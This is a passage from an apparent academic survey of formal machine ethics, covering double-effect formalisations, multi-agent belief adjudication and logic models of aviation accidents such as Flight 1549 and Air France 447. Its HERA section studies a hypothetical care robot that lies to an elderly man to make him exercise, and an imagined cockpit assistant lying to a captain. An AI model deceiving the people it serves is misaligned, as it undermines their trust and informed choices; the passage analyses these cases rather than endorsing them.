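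The informal doctrine also requires that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. Checking this means reasoning about what the agent would have preferred if things had been different, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left for later work.

The two simulations contained 39 and 38 formulas. Each took about 0.6 seconds without the action. With the action, the switch case took 1.1 seconds and the push case took 0.8. Checking the first, third and fourth clauses took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. Checking whether the harm was a means took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 for the push. A cockpit assistant with 40 seconds to spare could finish this in time, but a real flight would involve far more than 39 formulas, and no program can settle every question in first-order logic.

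The program gave the verdicts that the doctrine's supporters expect. But the clauses about intention didn't affect those verdicts, because the agent in both cases intends only to save two people. The verdicts differ only because of the test for whether the harm is a means of saving them.

### What counts as a means

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program tests whether a harm is a means to a good effect by deleting every statement that mentions the person harmed and checking whether the good effect still follows. Switching the trolley would save the two people even if the man on the side track weren't there, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, nothing would stop the trolley without the man, so the program classifies his death as a means.

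Lindner and colleagues use a program that deletes only the harmful effect from the plan, runs the plan again and checks whether it still reaches the goal. The program does this for every combination of places where the effect occurs. Their example shows why, using a plan that turns on a lamp and lights a candle. Deleting the light from either one leaves the room bright, so the program has to delete both to show that the plan needs light.

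Their test gives the usual verdict on the push because their model treats "dead on the track" as a single fact. If the designer instead recorded "his body is on the track" and "he is dead" separately, deleting the death would leave the body in place, the trolley would still stop, and the program would classify the death as a side effect. The verdict therefore depends on how the designer divides up the facts.

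Removing the victim avoids that problem but can remove too much. Suppose the switch works only because the man on the side track unlocked it earlier. Deleting every statement about him also deletes the unlocking, so the switch no longer works and the two people die. The program would then treat his death as a means, although his death did nothing to save them.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord sketch a simpler test for STRIPS planners. An effect counts as a means if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the good. Lindner and colleagues object that this ignores which actions contribute to which parts of the goal. Suppose the assistant avoids a hill by climbing sharply, and the climb injures a flight attendant. A colleague then gives her first aid, and the aircraft lands. Her injury is a precondition of the first aid, which comes before the landing, so the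 test counts the injury as a means of landing. A plan that left her without help would pass. Both plans pass Lindner and colleagues' test when landing is the goal, because the aircraft would land whether or not she was injured.

### When the means is a false belief

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel apply the doctrine to a lie in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. (HERA is their software library for judging actions under several ethical principles.) A care robot wants the elderly Mr Smith to exercise, so it falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The model gives his false belief a value of −1 and his health +5.

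The utilitarian principle requires the robot to lie to Mr Smith. The doctrine of double effect forbids the lie because the robot uses his false belief to get him to exercise. HERA tests whether the exercise depends on that belief by setting the variable for it to "false" in the model and following the consequences. Without the belief, Mr Smith has no motivation, doesn't exercise and stays unhealthy.

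Like the rule against deceiving the captain, this test works only if the program represents what the person believes. HERA stores Mr Smith's false belief as a single item that is either true or false, with no belief operator, so the test doesn't require a logic of belief.

The cockpit assistant could similarly lie to the mistaken captain by telling her that air traffic control has ordered a climb, which would make her climb. If the model gives her false belief any negative value, the doctrine forbids the lie even when it is the only way to save everyone on board, because no amount of good makes up for a harmful means. A designer who finds this unacceptable would have to treat the lie as harmless or use another principle.

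HERA's test can also be surprisingly permissive. Suppose an overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest person into the sea. He would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing him overboard doesn't count as the cause of his death, and HERA's version of the doctrine permits it.

### Two drivers and one dog

Comparing two agents that do the same thing with the same result isolates the role of intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems, each of which must hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog. The first does so only to spare the human, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill them whenever it can. The doctrine of double effect permits only the first system's act.

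The groups record intention differently:

| Formalisation | How it records what the agent intends | Why the second driver fails |
|---|---|---|
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | A separate intention operator | The program can prove that it intends the dog's death |
| Lindner and colleagues, for plans | The goal of the plan | Its goal includes a harmful fact |
| HERA | A list of intended effects for each action | The list includes a harmful effect |

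All three distinguish between the two drivers, but only if someone has recorded the second driver's aim. The moral values must also come from outside the system. If the program took them from what the second driver had learned to like, the dog's death would count as a benefit, and intending it would not count as wrong.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require a system to reveal at least its intentions and prohibitions. A STRIPS planner already does this for intentions, because it has an explicit goal. Many other systems only maximise a reward, and intentions can't simply be inferred from what a system values. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but they think it is out of reach, so they don't intend to win it. If a system reveals only its actions, nobody can check it against the doctrine. Someone could ask it to state its intentions, but the check would then rely on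 its honesty.

### Permissibility and blame

Some philosophers think the second driver's act is just as permissible as the first's. Markoč (2016) argues that intentions may show what kind of people we are and whether we deserve praise or blame, but are never in themselves a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden. T. M. Scanlon also questions whether the difference between intended and merely foreseen harm has the moral importance the doctrine gives it. His alternative treats the permissibility of an act, its meaning and the agent's blameworthiness as separate matters. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, finds this alternative viable but adds that Scanlon may overlook how useful the doctrine is in particular dilemmas.

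The example of the two drivers shows why the objection is powerful. If the second driver may not hit the dog, its only other option is to hit the human, and it would be absurd for a person to die because the car had a bad motive for sparing her.

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that ordinary moral judgment takes intentions into account. Cushman's welding stories suggest that it does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also cite a large study of trolley dilemmas by Hauser and colleagues, in which people's choices fitted the doctrine whatever their background. But surveys can't show that people's judgments are right. The contrast between the switch and the push is also weak evidence about intention, because the two cases differ in how the harm comes about.

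A better reply is that intentions affect what a machine will do next. The two drivers' acts have the same result if the dog stays where it is, but if it jumps clear, the first driver carries on down the road, while the second may swerve after it. Markoč's position is consistent with this reply, because he denies only that intentions matter in their own right, not that they can be evidence of future harm.

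This suggests that a planning program should apply the intention test to its goal before judging the action. If the goal includes killing the dog, the program should delete that part and plan again. It will still hit the dog if that is the only way to spare the human, but it will no longer chase a dog that has escaped.

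## From conflicting reports to a landing plan: US Airways Flight 1549

In the trolley tests, the program knows where the trolley is heading and how many people are on each track. A machine in a cockpit has to rely on instruments and on what people tell it, and these may conflict. Giancola, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Varela addressed this problem in a 2020 conference paper and a 2022 chapter, *Making Maximally Ethical Decisions via Cognitive Likelihood and Formal Planning*, both listed among the publications of the RAIR Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They consider an agent that has an obligation and a set of beliefs, some of which may be inconsistent, and must find the actions most likely to meet the obligation.

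The example is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost power in both engines after leaving New York in 2009 and landed in the Hudson River. The agent first decides what to believe, and how strongly, by comparing the arguments on each side, a step called adjudication. A planner then looks for actions that fulfil the obligation, given those beliefs. Adjudication is easier to follow in a case that depends on a single yes-or-no question.

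### Drones, a radar and a former hospital

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, imagine a NATO squad with intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians. The squad must decide whether to destroy the building, which may still have civilians inside. Two kinds of drone and a soldier with wall-penetrating radar examine it, and a program called the adjudicator collects their reports.

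The squad follows the doctrine of double effect. Bringsjord and colleagues treat four of its five clauses as settled, because only the clause about net good depends on who is in the building. They give the strike a value in each case, where γ is a positive threshold:

| Who is inside | Value of the strike |
|---|---|
| People planning an attack, and no civilians | γ |
| Nobody planning an attack | 0 |
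| Civilians, with or without attackers | −γ |

The strike passes only in the first case. (As printed, the clause demands a value greater than γ, which would rule out even that case, so they presumably mean "at least γ".)

A high-altitude drone detects nobody. It has a stored statement that it is good at such scans, so it concludes that the building is empty and therefore contains no attackers. A low-altitude drone then hits a software bug while scanning someone in a doorway, and reports a person who is both inside and not inside. Next, the radar picks up two people near a desk who seem to be assembling a weapon, which suggests that they are planning an attack. Finally, the squad patches the low-altitude drone and sends it back to look through a window, where it identifies the people as civilians and the supposed weapon as a car engine.

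Because anything follows from a contradiction, applying the usual rule for belief to the contradictory report would have the faulty drone believe both that the strike passes and that it fails. The adjudicator instead records that the drone withholds judgement, meaning that it believes neither. This record comes from background information that the designers gave the adjudicator, since the drone doesn't meet the definition of withholding.

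### Four levels of belief

The adjudicator doesn't simply accept or reject a statement. It believes the statement at one of four levels, which depend on what it thinks the other agents believe:

| Level | What the adjudicator believes about a statement P |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least one other agent believes P |
| 2 | Level 1 holds, and believing P is more reasonable than withholding judgement on it |
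| 3 | Level 2 holds, and believing P is more reasonable than believing its denial |
| 4 | Every agent believes P |

Other things being equal, the adjudicator finds one attitude "more reasonable" than another if it thinks more agents hold the first. The formal definition is looser. It requires only that for every agent with the rival attitude there is some agent with the favoured one. This can be the same agent each time, so one radar could offset a hundred drones that disagree with it. Bringsjord and colleagues evidently intend the adjudicator to compare the number of agents on each side.

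The next table applies a strict count to the statement that the strike fails, and compares the result with the level they report.

| Latest report | Devices that believe it fails | Undecided | Devices that believe it passes | Reported level | Level by strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High drone: building empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Low drone: contradiction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Radar: attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
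| Repaired low drone: civilians | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, one device believes the statement and one is undecided, so belief is no more popular than withholding and the statement doesn't get past level 1. If a tie were enough, the statement would satisfy level 2, but also level 3, because no device yet believes that the strike passes. Neither reading gives the reported level 2. The error doesn't affect the outcome, since both columns end at level 3. The adjudicator concludes that the strike fails the clause about net good and that the doctrine therefore does not permit the squad to destroy the building.

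The verdict looks right, but the two drones that support it give very different accounts of the building. One reports that it is empty and the other reports civilians. They agree that nobody inside is planning an attack and that the strike would fail, but not on whether anyone is there. Taking a majority vote on each underlying question produces a strange picture:

| Question | High drone | Radar | Repaired low drone | Majority |
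|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anyone inside? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is anyone inside planning an attack? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Are there civilians inside? | No | No | Yes | No |

The majority answers describe a building with somebody in it who is neither a civilian nor planning an attack, but no device reported such a situation. The strike still fails, but the squad would now think it merely pointless, even though the repaired drone's report implies that it would kill civilians.

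### Counting heads or weighing arguments

Voting theory has a long history of results like this. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless one individual dictates the result. Dietrich and List, among others, proved similar theorems about combining yes-or-no judgements. Bringsjord and colleagues expected critics to say that these theorems rule out an adjudicator.

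One of their replies is that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the adjudicator is a kind of dictator, though a benevolent one, or a "philosopher king". This is unconvincing, because a dictator in Arrow's sense is one of the voters, and the adjudicator doesn't vote. Their other reply, that the devices send more than votes, is much better. Each device must support its claim with an argument, and the adjudicator may set a claim aside if a rival claim has a stronger argument.

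That is a good description of what an adjudicator should do, and Bringsjord and colleagues say the hospital case is an example. But the levels in that case come from the number of devices on each side. The definition doesn't account for why a device believes what it does, how good its sensor is, or whether it had a software bug an hour ago.

The reliability of the devices can matter more than how many of them agree. Suppose that beforehand the strike is as likely to pass as to fail, that the devices make independent errors, and that each is right 80% of the time. Two reports against the strike and one in favour leave a 20% chance that it passes. If the favourable report comes from a radar that is right 95% of the time, and the other two come from drones that are each right only 70% of the time, the chance rises to 78%. A 22% chance of bombing the wrong people may still be far too high, but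 the squad can weigh that figure against the danger of leaving the attackers alone. The four levels provide no such figure, and the worked case requires no more confidence to approve a strike than to refuse one. If two devices had reported attackers and one had reported civilians, the adjudicator would have believed at level 3 that the strike passes.

Agreement is better evidence when the sources are independent. *Reasoning with Inconsistency* (Giancola and Bringsjord, 2020) gives the example of a cockpit where one pilot's display disagrees with both the other pilot's display and the backup instruments. Each pilot's display has its own sensors, so a program has good reason to distrust the one that disagrees. Two displays fed by the same faulty sensor would also agree, and a program that only counted matching displays would trust them.

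Bringsjord and colleagues ran part of the hospital case in ShadowProver, their theorem prover. Working out what each report implied about the strike took between 2.87 and 3.82 seconds, and all four took about 13 seconds. They describe the implementation as partial and concede that they took liberties in assuming that the devices could turn raw sensor data into accurate formulas, since doing so is a huge problem in its own right. They also discuss the objection that people must write the system's background knowledge by hand. They hope to connect the system to existing databases of knowledge, and suggest that automated reasoning might produce new beliefs from what a machine perceives.

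### Arguments with strengths

To weigh arguments, a program needs a measure of each one's strength. John Pollock, a philosopher who also built AI systems, assigned a strength between 0 and 1 to every statement his program OSCAR started from. A stronger argument could defeat a weaker one, and the program could withdraw a conclusion when new information arrived. Pollock insisted that these strengths were not probabilities. Bringsjord and colleagues admire OSCAR but want an adjudicator that can also reason about what people know and believe. They want a machine to be able to check every step of an argument, including steps that make a conclusion likely without proving it.

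Their answer is an extended version of DCEC in which every belief carries a whole number from −6 to 6. They call these numbers strength factors, and they work as likelihood levels on a finer scale than the four in the hospital case. Three rules from the appendix to the 2021 paper matter most:

```
PERCEPTION:       if an agent perceives Q, it later believes Q at level 4
WEAKEST PREMISE:  if an agent's beliefs together imply Q, it believes Q
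                  at the lowest level among them, provided that they
                  do not contradict one another
DENIAL:           believing Q at level s is the same as
                  believing "not Q" at level -s
```

At level 0, a statement and its denial are equally believable. The condition in the second rule stops the faulty drone from believing everything, and it does so without any special background information.

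*Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents* (Giancola, 2023) develops the approach in most detail. Its opening example is a driver whose light has just turned green. A car approaching from the left is speeding up, although its light has turned red. The driver thinks it highly likely that the car will run the light, and so waits despite having the right of way. Nobody at a junction makes this judgement by estimating a probability from every recorded case of a driver accelerating towards a red light, although such an estimate is possible. Giancola argues that machines that deal with people need to model this kind of reasoning, in which likelihood is a quality of a belief and has no numerical probability. The numbers on the scale only show order, so level 4 is stronger than level 2 but not twice as strong. He implemented the rules in ShadowAdjudicator, a program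 that builds arguments, assigns levels to them and compares them, using ShadowProver for the purely deductive parts.

In related work, Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues apply adjudication directly to actions. In *Adjudication of Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, several agents argue for different things a self-driving car might do, and an adjudicator chooses between them.

The weakest-premise rule is easy to explain, but it is often too optimistic. Several statements together are never more likely to be true than the least likely one alone, and they can be far less likely. Suppose a plan works only if four independent things go right, each with a chance of 0.8. The chance that all four do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. Under the rule, the plan is as believable as any one of the four, so a program could prefer it to a plan that needs only one thing to go right, with a chance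 of 0.7. The rule is accurate only when the other premises are sure to be true if the weakest one is.

The perception rule is also crude, because it gives level 4 to whatever an agent perceives, even in fog. *Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception*, a later paper from the same laboratory, begins with this problem. It describes Alice, who sees a blue cube on a table, and Bob, who looks at the same table through his glasses and insists that it is an orange sphere. Deductive logic can show that they disagree but not whom to believe.

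### An aircraft without engines

On the afternoon of 15 January 2009, Flight 1549 took off from New York's LaGuardia airport. Minutes later the aircraft, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of birds and lost power in both engines. The crew landed it in the Hudson. According to AeroSafety World (2009), a flight-safety magazine, the landing destroyed the aircraft, but all 155 people on board survived. The magazine credits this partly to training and experience, but mainly to the crew's decision-making.

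An aircraft without thrust glides, trading height for distance. Every turn uses up height and reduces how far it can go, and the crew can't go round for a second attempt. The crew of Flight 1549 could turn back to LaGuardia, head for Teterboro airport in New Jersey, or come down in the river. A runway is a much better place to land than a river if the aircraft can reach it, but a glide that falls short over New York or New Jersey could kill people on the ground as well as everybody on board.

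The air traffic controller offered runways at both airports, but the captain judged that he could reach neither. The formal treatment must represent the controller's belief that a runway is within reach, the captain's conflicting belief that none is, and the obligation to keep the people on board alive.

A reconstruction with the three rules above, using invented levels, shows how a machine assistant could reach the captain's decision. The controller tells the assistant that the aircraft can reach LaGuardia. DCEC has a rule for what people say, and from this statement it lets the assistant infer only that the controller believes it. To decide whether to believe it too, the assistant has to compare the arguments:

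| Conclusion | Premises, with the assistant's levels | Level of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft can reach LaGuardia | The runway is clear (5); the airport is close enough to glide to (2) | 2 |
| The aircraft cannot reach LaGuardia | Both engines are out (4); without thrust, the aircraft is too low to turn back and glide there (3) | 3 |

The assistant can't combine these premises, because together they imply a contradiction. It accepts the stronger argument and believes at level 3 that LaGuardia is out of reach, which by the denial rule is the same as believing at level −3 that the aircraft can get there. Suppose that a similar comparison rules out Teterboro at the same level. The assistant then asks how well its beliefs support the claim that everyone will survive under each plan:

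| Plan | What everyone's survival depends on | Support for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia | Reaching the runway (−3); landing safely on it (5) | None |
| Teterboro | Reaching the runway (−3); landing safely on it (5) | None |
| Hudson | Reaching the river (4); surviving the landing (1) | 1 |

The river is the best option despite its very weak support, because the other plans have none. The planner then has to convert this choice into a sequence of actions, such as turning to follow the river, telling the controller, telling the cabin crew to prepare for a water landing, and bringing the aircraft down. The two messages are meant to change what people believe. The cabin crew can't prepare passengers for a landing they don't know about, and rescuers will go where the controller thinks the aircraft is heading.

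Changing a single input can change the landing site, even though the logic works correctly in both cases. If the assistant believed only at level 1 that the aircraft was too low to turn back, the controller's argument would be stronger. The assistant would then believe at level 2 that the aircraft could reach LaGuardia, and a safe landing there would have level 2 support, compared with level 1 for a river landing.

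The rules also don't explain why the river is on the list. A program will consider the river only if a designer has listed rivers as possible landing sites or given the program a way to recognise a long, flat stretch of water as a substitute for a runway.

Giancola and his three co-authors produced a retrospective case study, so they knew how the flight had ended when they formalised it. Anyone with that knowledge can choose premises and levels that lead to a river landing. One flight that ended well can't show whether the same choices would work on a flight where turning back was right.

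### All or nothing

An agent that only maximizes its chance of meeting an obligation ignores how bad a failure would be. Suppose it must keep all 155 people alive. If it turns back, there is a 60% chance that everyone survives, but otherwise everyone dies. If it lands in the river, there is a 50% chance that everyone survives, but otherwise five people die. The agent would turn back, even though an average of 62 people would die, compared with 2.5 in the river. For the same reason, an agent obliged to save all ten miners would block one of the shafts.

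A designer could restate the obligation, for example as a duty to keep the expected number of deaths as low as possible. But an expected number is an average weighted by probability, and nobody can calculate one from likelihood levels that are only ranked. A designer could instead rank several duties, such as saving everyone, saving at least 150 people and saving at least 100. The program would then need a rule for comparing a plan that supports the first duty at level 1 with another that supports the second at level 4. That rule would have to account for how much a greater risk to life matters, which the likelihood levels don't measure.

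### Planning the glide without beliefs

Other engineers have treated Flight 1549 as a flight-planning problem. In 2010 Ella Atkins evaluated an emergency flight planner on a case inspired by the accident. Under her stated assumptions, the planner found ways to land on a runway without modeling what anyone believed. Such results depend on how far the aircraft can glide, the wind and how soon the turn begins. A path that works if the crew turns at once may end short of the runway if they first spend half a minute trying to restart the engines.

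The US National Science Foundation has also funded Evangelos Theodorou of Georgia Tech and three colleagues at the University of Illinois to design an autopilot inspired by the flight. Georgia Tech (2019) describes the aim as replacing human heroics with solid engineering.

The reconstruction depends on whether the aircraft was too low to turn back, which a path planner can work out. This is a question of physics, so a calculation of the glide is a much better guide than a level somebody has typed in. If the planner is fast, it could also make most of the adjudication unnecessary. Once the assistant has calculated that every path to LaGuardia ends short of the runway, it can rule out LaGuardia without weighing the controller's opinion.

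The assistant also has to allow for the time its own reasoning takes. The hospital case took about 13 seconds to compute. An aircraft sinking at 20 feet a second would lose about 260 feet in that time, and a runway within reach when the program started might be out of reach when it finished. Any belief that the aircraft can reach a runway must therefore include a time, as beliefs in DCEC do.

### What the beliefs add

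The laboratory's main reason for going beyond paths and probabilities is that people need arguments. *Argument-based inductive logics* illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors, one of which hides a million dollars. The host, who knows where the money is, opens another door to show that it isn't there, and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching is the better policy, but most people think they should stay, and many mathematicians have insisted that staying is right. If someone is sure that switching is wrong, a machine won't help by just telling them to switch, but it may well help by giving an argument that they or another program can check.

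A captain told to land in a river would want a reason at least as much as the contestant does. A planner like Atkins's could give one without a logic of belief, by drawing the best available path to LaGuardia on a screen and showing that it ends short of the runway. Most pilots would probably find that easier to check than a proof.

The laboratory's second answer is that people rarely reason with probabilities, and often get them wrong when they try. *Argument-based inductive logics* cites the Linda problem, an experiment in which many people judge a detailed description of a woman to be more probable than one part of that description, although the whole can never be more probable than a part. Such errors are a good reason to be careful about how a machine presents probabilities to a crew, but a weaker reason for the machine not to use them. A program could calculate with probabilities and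 then tell the captain that a landing at LaGuardia is "very unlikely".

Giancola's red-light example points to a better reason. Reliable probabilities need relevant data, and double engine failures just after take-off are rare. A made-up probability of 0.73 looks more precise than it is, whereas "likely" is clearly a rough judgement. But a designer also has to make up the levels, and someone who is unsure of a probability can give a range, such as 0.5 to 0.8, and check whether the decision changes within it. Which method is better for ethical decisions is unsettled. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) lists the choice between probabilistic, fuzzy and evidential representations as an open research question, along with how each affects a system's stability.

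Representing beliefs helps the assistant most clearly when other people are mistaken. The assistant can use probabilities alone to estimate that the aircraft has a 10% chance of reaching LaGuardia. But if the controller is still clearing a runway there, the assistant also needs to work out that the controller thinks the chance is much higher, find the false belief behind that estimate, and correct it. Perhaps the controller doesn't know that both engines have failed. Saying "We have lost both engines and are landing in the river" is then more useful than repeating that the aircraft can't make the runway, because the controller learns about the engines and the rescuers learn where to send their boats.

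## Accidents that turned on what crews believed or intended

The captain of Flight 1549 understood what had happened to his aircraft, but the controller was mistaken. On other flights, the people at the controls have been mistaken or have meant harm. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, a pilot seems to have misunderstood what his aircraft was doing. Over the German town of Überlingen in 2002, a crew heard one instruction from a controller and the opposite one from a machine. On Germanwings Flight 9525 in 2015, the co-pilot almost certainly crashed the aircraft on purpose. Researchers' formal models of all three accidents give some idea of what a machine would have to represent to notice such states of mind.

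### Air France 447 and the missing belief

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice probably blocked one of the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed displays disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from a mode called Normal Law to one called Alternate Law 2. In Normal Law, the computers stop the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Alternate Law 2 lacks that protection. The pilot pulled the nose up hard, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

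Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, tries to work backwards from the pilot's action to what he didn't know. His Dynamic Agent Safety Logic extends dynamic epistemic logic, the possible-worlds approach to changing beliefs. Besides its preconditions, each action has a stricter set of conditions that make it safe. For a hard nose-up command, the safety conditions compare with the actual ones like this:

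| | Safe if | When the pilot pulled |
|---|---|---|
| Control mode | Normal Law | Alternate Law 2 |
| Left airspeed display | Cruising speed | Very slow |
| Backup airspeed display | Cruising speed | Very slow |
| Right airspeed display | Cruising speed | Cruising speed (an assumption, as there was no recording of it) |

If SAFE stands for all four conditions in the middle column, the inference runs as follows:

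```
1.  the pilot pulls the nose up hard
2.  not SAFE                            from the instruments
3.  B(pilot, SAFE)                      from 1: people act only if they believe

the action is safe
4.  not K(pilot, SAFE)                  from 2: only truths can count as knowledge
5.  B(pilot, K(pilot, SAFE))            from 3: people who believe something

believe that they know it
6.  not K(pilot, not K(pilot, SAFE))    from 5: beliefs are consistent, and

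people believe what they know
```

The last line means that the pilot does not know that he doesn't know. Ahrenbach proved this in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. He also proved a general version for anyone who performs an action whose safety conditions are not met. Coq can confirm that these conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of pilots.

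The argument depends mostly on the assumption behind line 3, which is too strong. It implies that people never do what they know is unsafe. A captain who knowingly takes a risk would therefore count as mistaken, and so would a crew with no safe option left.

Alves, Bhatt and colleagues give two examples of the second problem in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2018), a report by Honeywell and SRI International for NASA. The crews of Birgenair Flight 301 and Aeroperu Flight 603 knew that their instruments were faulty, but they could not fly safely without them. In an earlier logic, Ahrenbach and Alwyn Goodloe had blamed both accidents on pilots who were unaware of their own ignorance.

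Alves and colleagues rebuilt the earlier logic and found that nothing in it connected an action to its safety conditions. If they had replaced the proposition about the instruments with "today is Christmas Day", the proof would still have worked on any other day. The 2017 version fixes this by attaching safety conditions to each action.

They also object that the pilot's error is most simply described as a false belief, and that line 6 adds little to this. This objection still applies, because under these axioms anyone with a false belief doesn't know that they don't know it. Many logics of knowledge include an axiom that people always know what they don't know. If Ahrenbach added it, the axioms would together imply that every belief is knowledge, so nobody could have a false belief.

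The inference also doesn't show which mistake mattered. Someone who believes that all four conditions hold believes each of them, so the logic implies that the pilot was wrong about the control mode and two airspeed displays. But he may well have noticed that the displays disagreed and been wrong only about the mode.

Ahrenbach wanted to turn the logic into a monitor that would run during flight. When a pilot made an unsafe input, the monitor would infer which readings he was unaware of and dim the less important displays until he corrected the input. Ahrenbach was still building a prototype in 2017.

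Alves and colleagues prefer a simpler model with no logic of belief. They store the pilot's beliefs as ordinary variables alongside the real state of the aircraft. They then use model checking, an automatic search through all the states a model can reach, to find out whether the aircraft can stall while the pilot's beliefs about stall protection are consistent. The search found a way in four steps:

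1. The probes block, the autopilot disconnects and the stall protection switches off.
2. The instruments disagree. The pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that the protection is on.
3. The pilot pulls the stick back.
4. The aircraft stalls, and only now does the pilot realise that the protection is off.

The search was almost certain to find this, because the modellers had included a rule that a pilot with these beliefs may pull back. They describe the example as a trivialised version of the accident, meant to test whether the method is feasible. It still shows that a program can represent a false belief explicitly and search for its consequences without any rules of inference for belief.

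### Other explanations of the same record

Ahrenbach thinks only the pilot's false belief that he was in Normal Law can explain what he did. But the French investigators also considered that he might have confused a stall with flying too fast. A pilot should push the stick forward in a stall and pull it back when flying too fast.

Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues, in *Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process*, start from that confusion. They reduce the accident to four steps:

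| Step | What the pilot could observe | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stall alarm, vibration, apparent acceleration | Pulled |
| 2 | No alarm or vibration; the aircraft is losing height; the flight director indicates "pull" | Pulled |
| 3 | The same as in step 2 | Pushed |
| 4 | Stall alarm; the aircraft is losing height; the flight director indicates "pull" | Pulled |

(The flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer to reach the programmed path.)

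The program assumes that the pilot was rational but ignored something. It starts with his beliefs and the rules he had learned, such as "the alarm means a stall", and adds what he observed and did at each step. When these conflict, the program searches for a minimal set of items that he could have ignored to remove the contradiction, meaning that putting any one of them back would restore it.

There is usually more than one such set. The program revises the pilot's beliefs twice at each step, and each time it has an average of 2.34 ways to do so. After four steps, this gives 903 scenarios. Here are three of them:

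| Step | Fits the investigators' account | Differs from their account | Absurd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores the alarm, and the rule that vibration means a stall | Ignores the vibration, and the rule that the alarm means a stall | Ignores every rule for recognising a stall or an overspeed |
| 2 | Ignores the rule that pulling ends an overspeed | The same | The same |
| 3 | Ignores the flight director | The same | Ignores the rule that he should follow the flight director |
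| 4 | Ignores the rule that the alarm means a stall | Ignores nothing | Ignores nothing |

In the middle scenario, the pilot doesn't connect the alarm with a stall. The investigators noted how little training pilots received on stalls and the stall alarm, which could explain why even a professional would miss the connection. At step 4, this pilot doesn't know what to do, which fits the remark "we don't understand a thing, we tried everything" on the cockpit voice recorder.

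Fouillard and colleagues separate plausible scenarios from absurd ones by looking for patterns that match known cognitive biases. For example, a pilot who repeats an action after it has failed shows commitment bias, and one who rejects an observation because it contradicts his prediction shows overconfidence. They sorted the scenarios by hand, using patterns that correspond to the investigators' analysis, and had not yet checked the results with aviation experts. The 903 explanations therefore include absurd ones, and their number shows how little can be concluded from the record alone.

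Each explanation calls for a different correction. If the pilot thought he was in Normal Law, an assistant should tell him that the stall protection was off. If he thought he was flying too fast, that message might seem irrelevant to him, and he would need to hear that the aircraft was too slow.

The stall alarm sounded more than 75 times during the flight, but repetition was not enough. The alarm was also misleading. It was silent at steps 2 and 3, although the aircraft was still falling, and came back when the pilot pushed the stick forward, which was the right response to a stall. He could easily have concluded that pushing had caused the stall. An assistant with a model of his beliefs could anticipate this and tell him to keep pushing despite the alarm.

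### Überlingen and the conflicting instructions

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on a collision course over southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft from their transponder signals. It alerts the pilots to the other aircraft about 48 seconds before a predicted collision, and at about 35 seconds it issues instructions for avoiding the collision.

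A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend just before they received a TCAS instruction to climb. They obeyed the controller. The Boeing's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided.

Rungta, Brat and colleagues, in *Aviation Safety*, explain why the controller noticed the conflict so late. He was working alone because his colleague was resting, which was normal practice at night. Maintenance had left him with a less capable radar system and no working telephone line to other control centres. He was also busy with a delayed flight to nearby Friedrichshafen. According to Rungta and colleagues, the regulations required pilots to follow TCAS when it contradicted a controller.

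TCAS works independently of equipment on the ground. It calculated its instructions from the movements of the two aircraft, without factoring in what the controller had just told one of the crews. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS was giving the crews.

Rungta and colleagues modelled the accident in Brahms, a language for simulating people and machines at work. Each simulated person or device has its own beliefs, which may differ from the facts and which determine the activities it begins. A radio call, for example, passes a belief from one person to another. A belief can also represent authority, such as "TCAS should overrule the controller", and a modeller can change this belief to see the effect. Activities take time, and their length can vary between runs.

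Ten simulated runs of the accident gave these results, where a collision means that the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other vertically:

| When the controller speaks | Runs | Collisions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before TCAS announces the traffic | 3 | 0 | The Tupolev is already descending when TCAS chooses its instructions, so TCAS tells the Boeing to climb |
| Between the announcement and the instructions | 5 | 2 | Both aircraft descend; two of the other runs miss by just over 100 feet and one by over 200 |
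| About ten seconds after the instructions | 2 | 0 | The Tupolev stays level and the Boeing passes more than 600 feet below |

Before the collision, the Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot to begin their descent just as TCAS issued its instructions. The Tupolev was still level and above the Boeing, so telling the Boeing to descend looked sensible. A system that represented the crew's intention to descend could have told the Boeing to climb instead.

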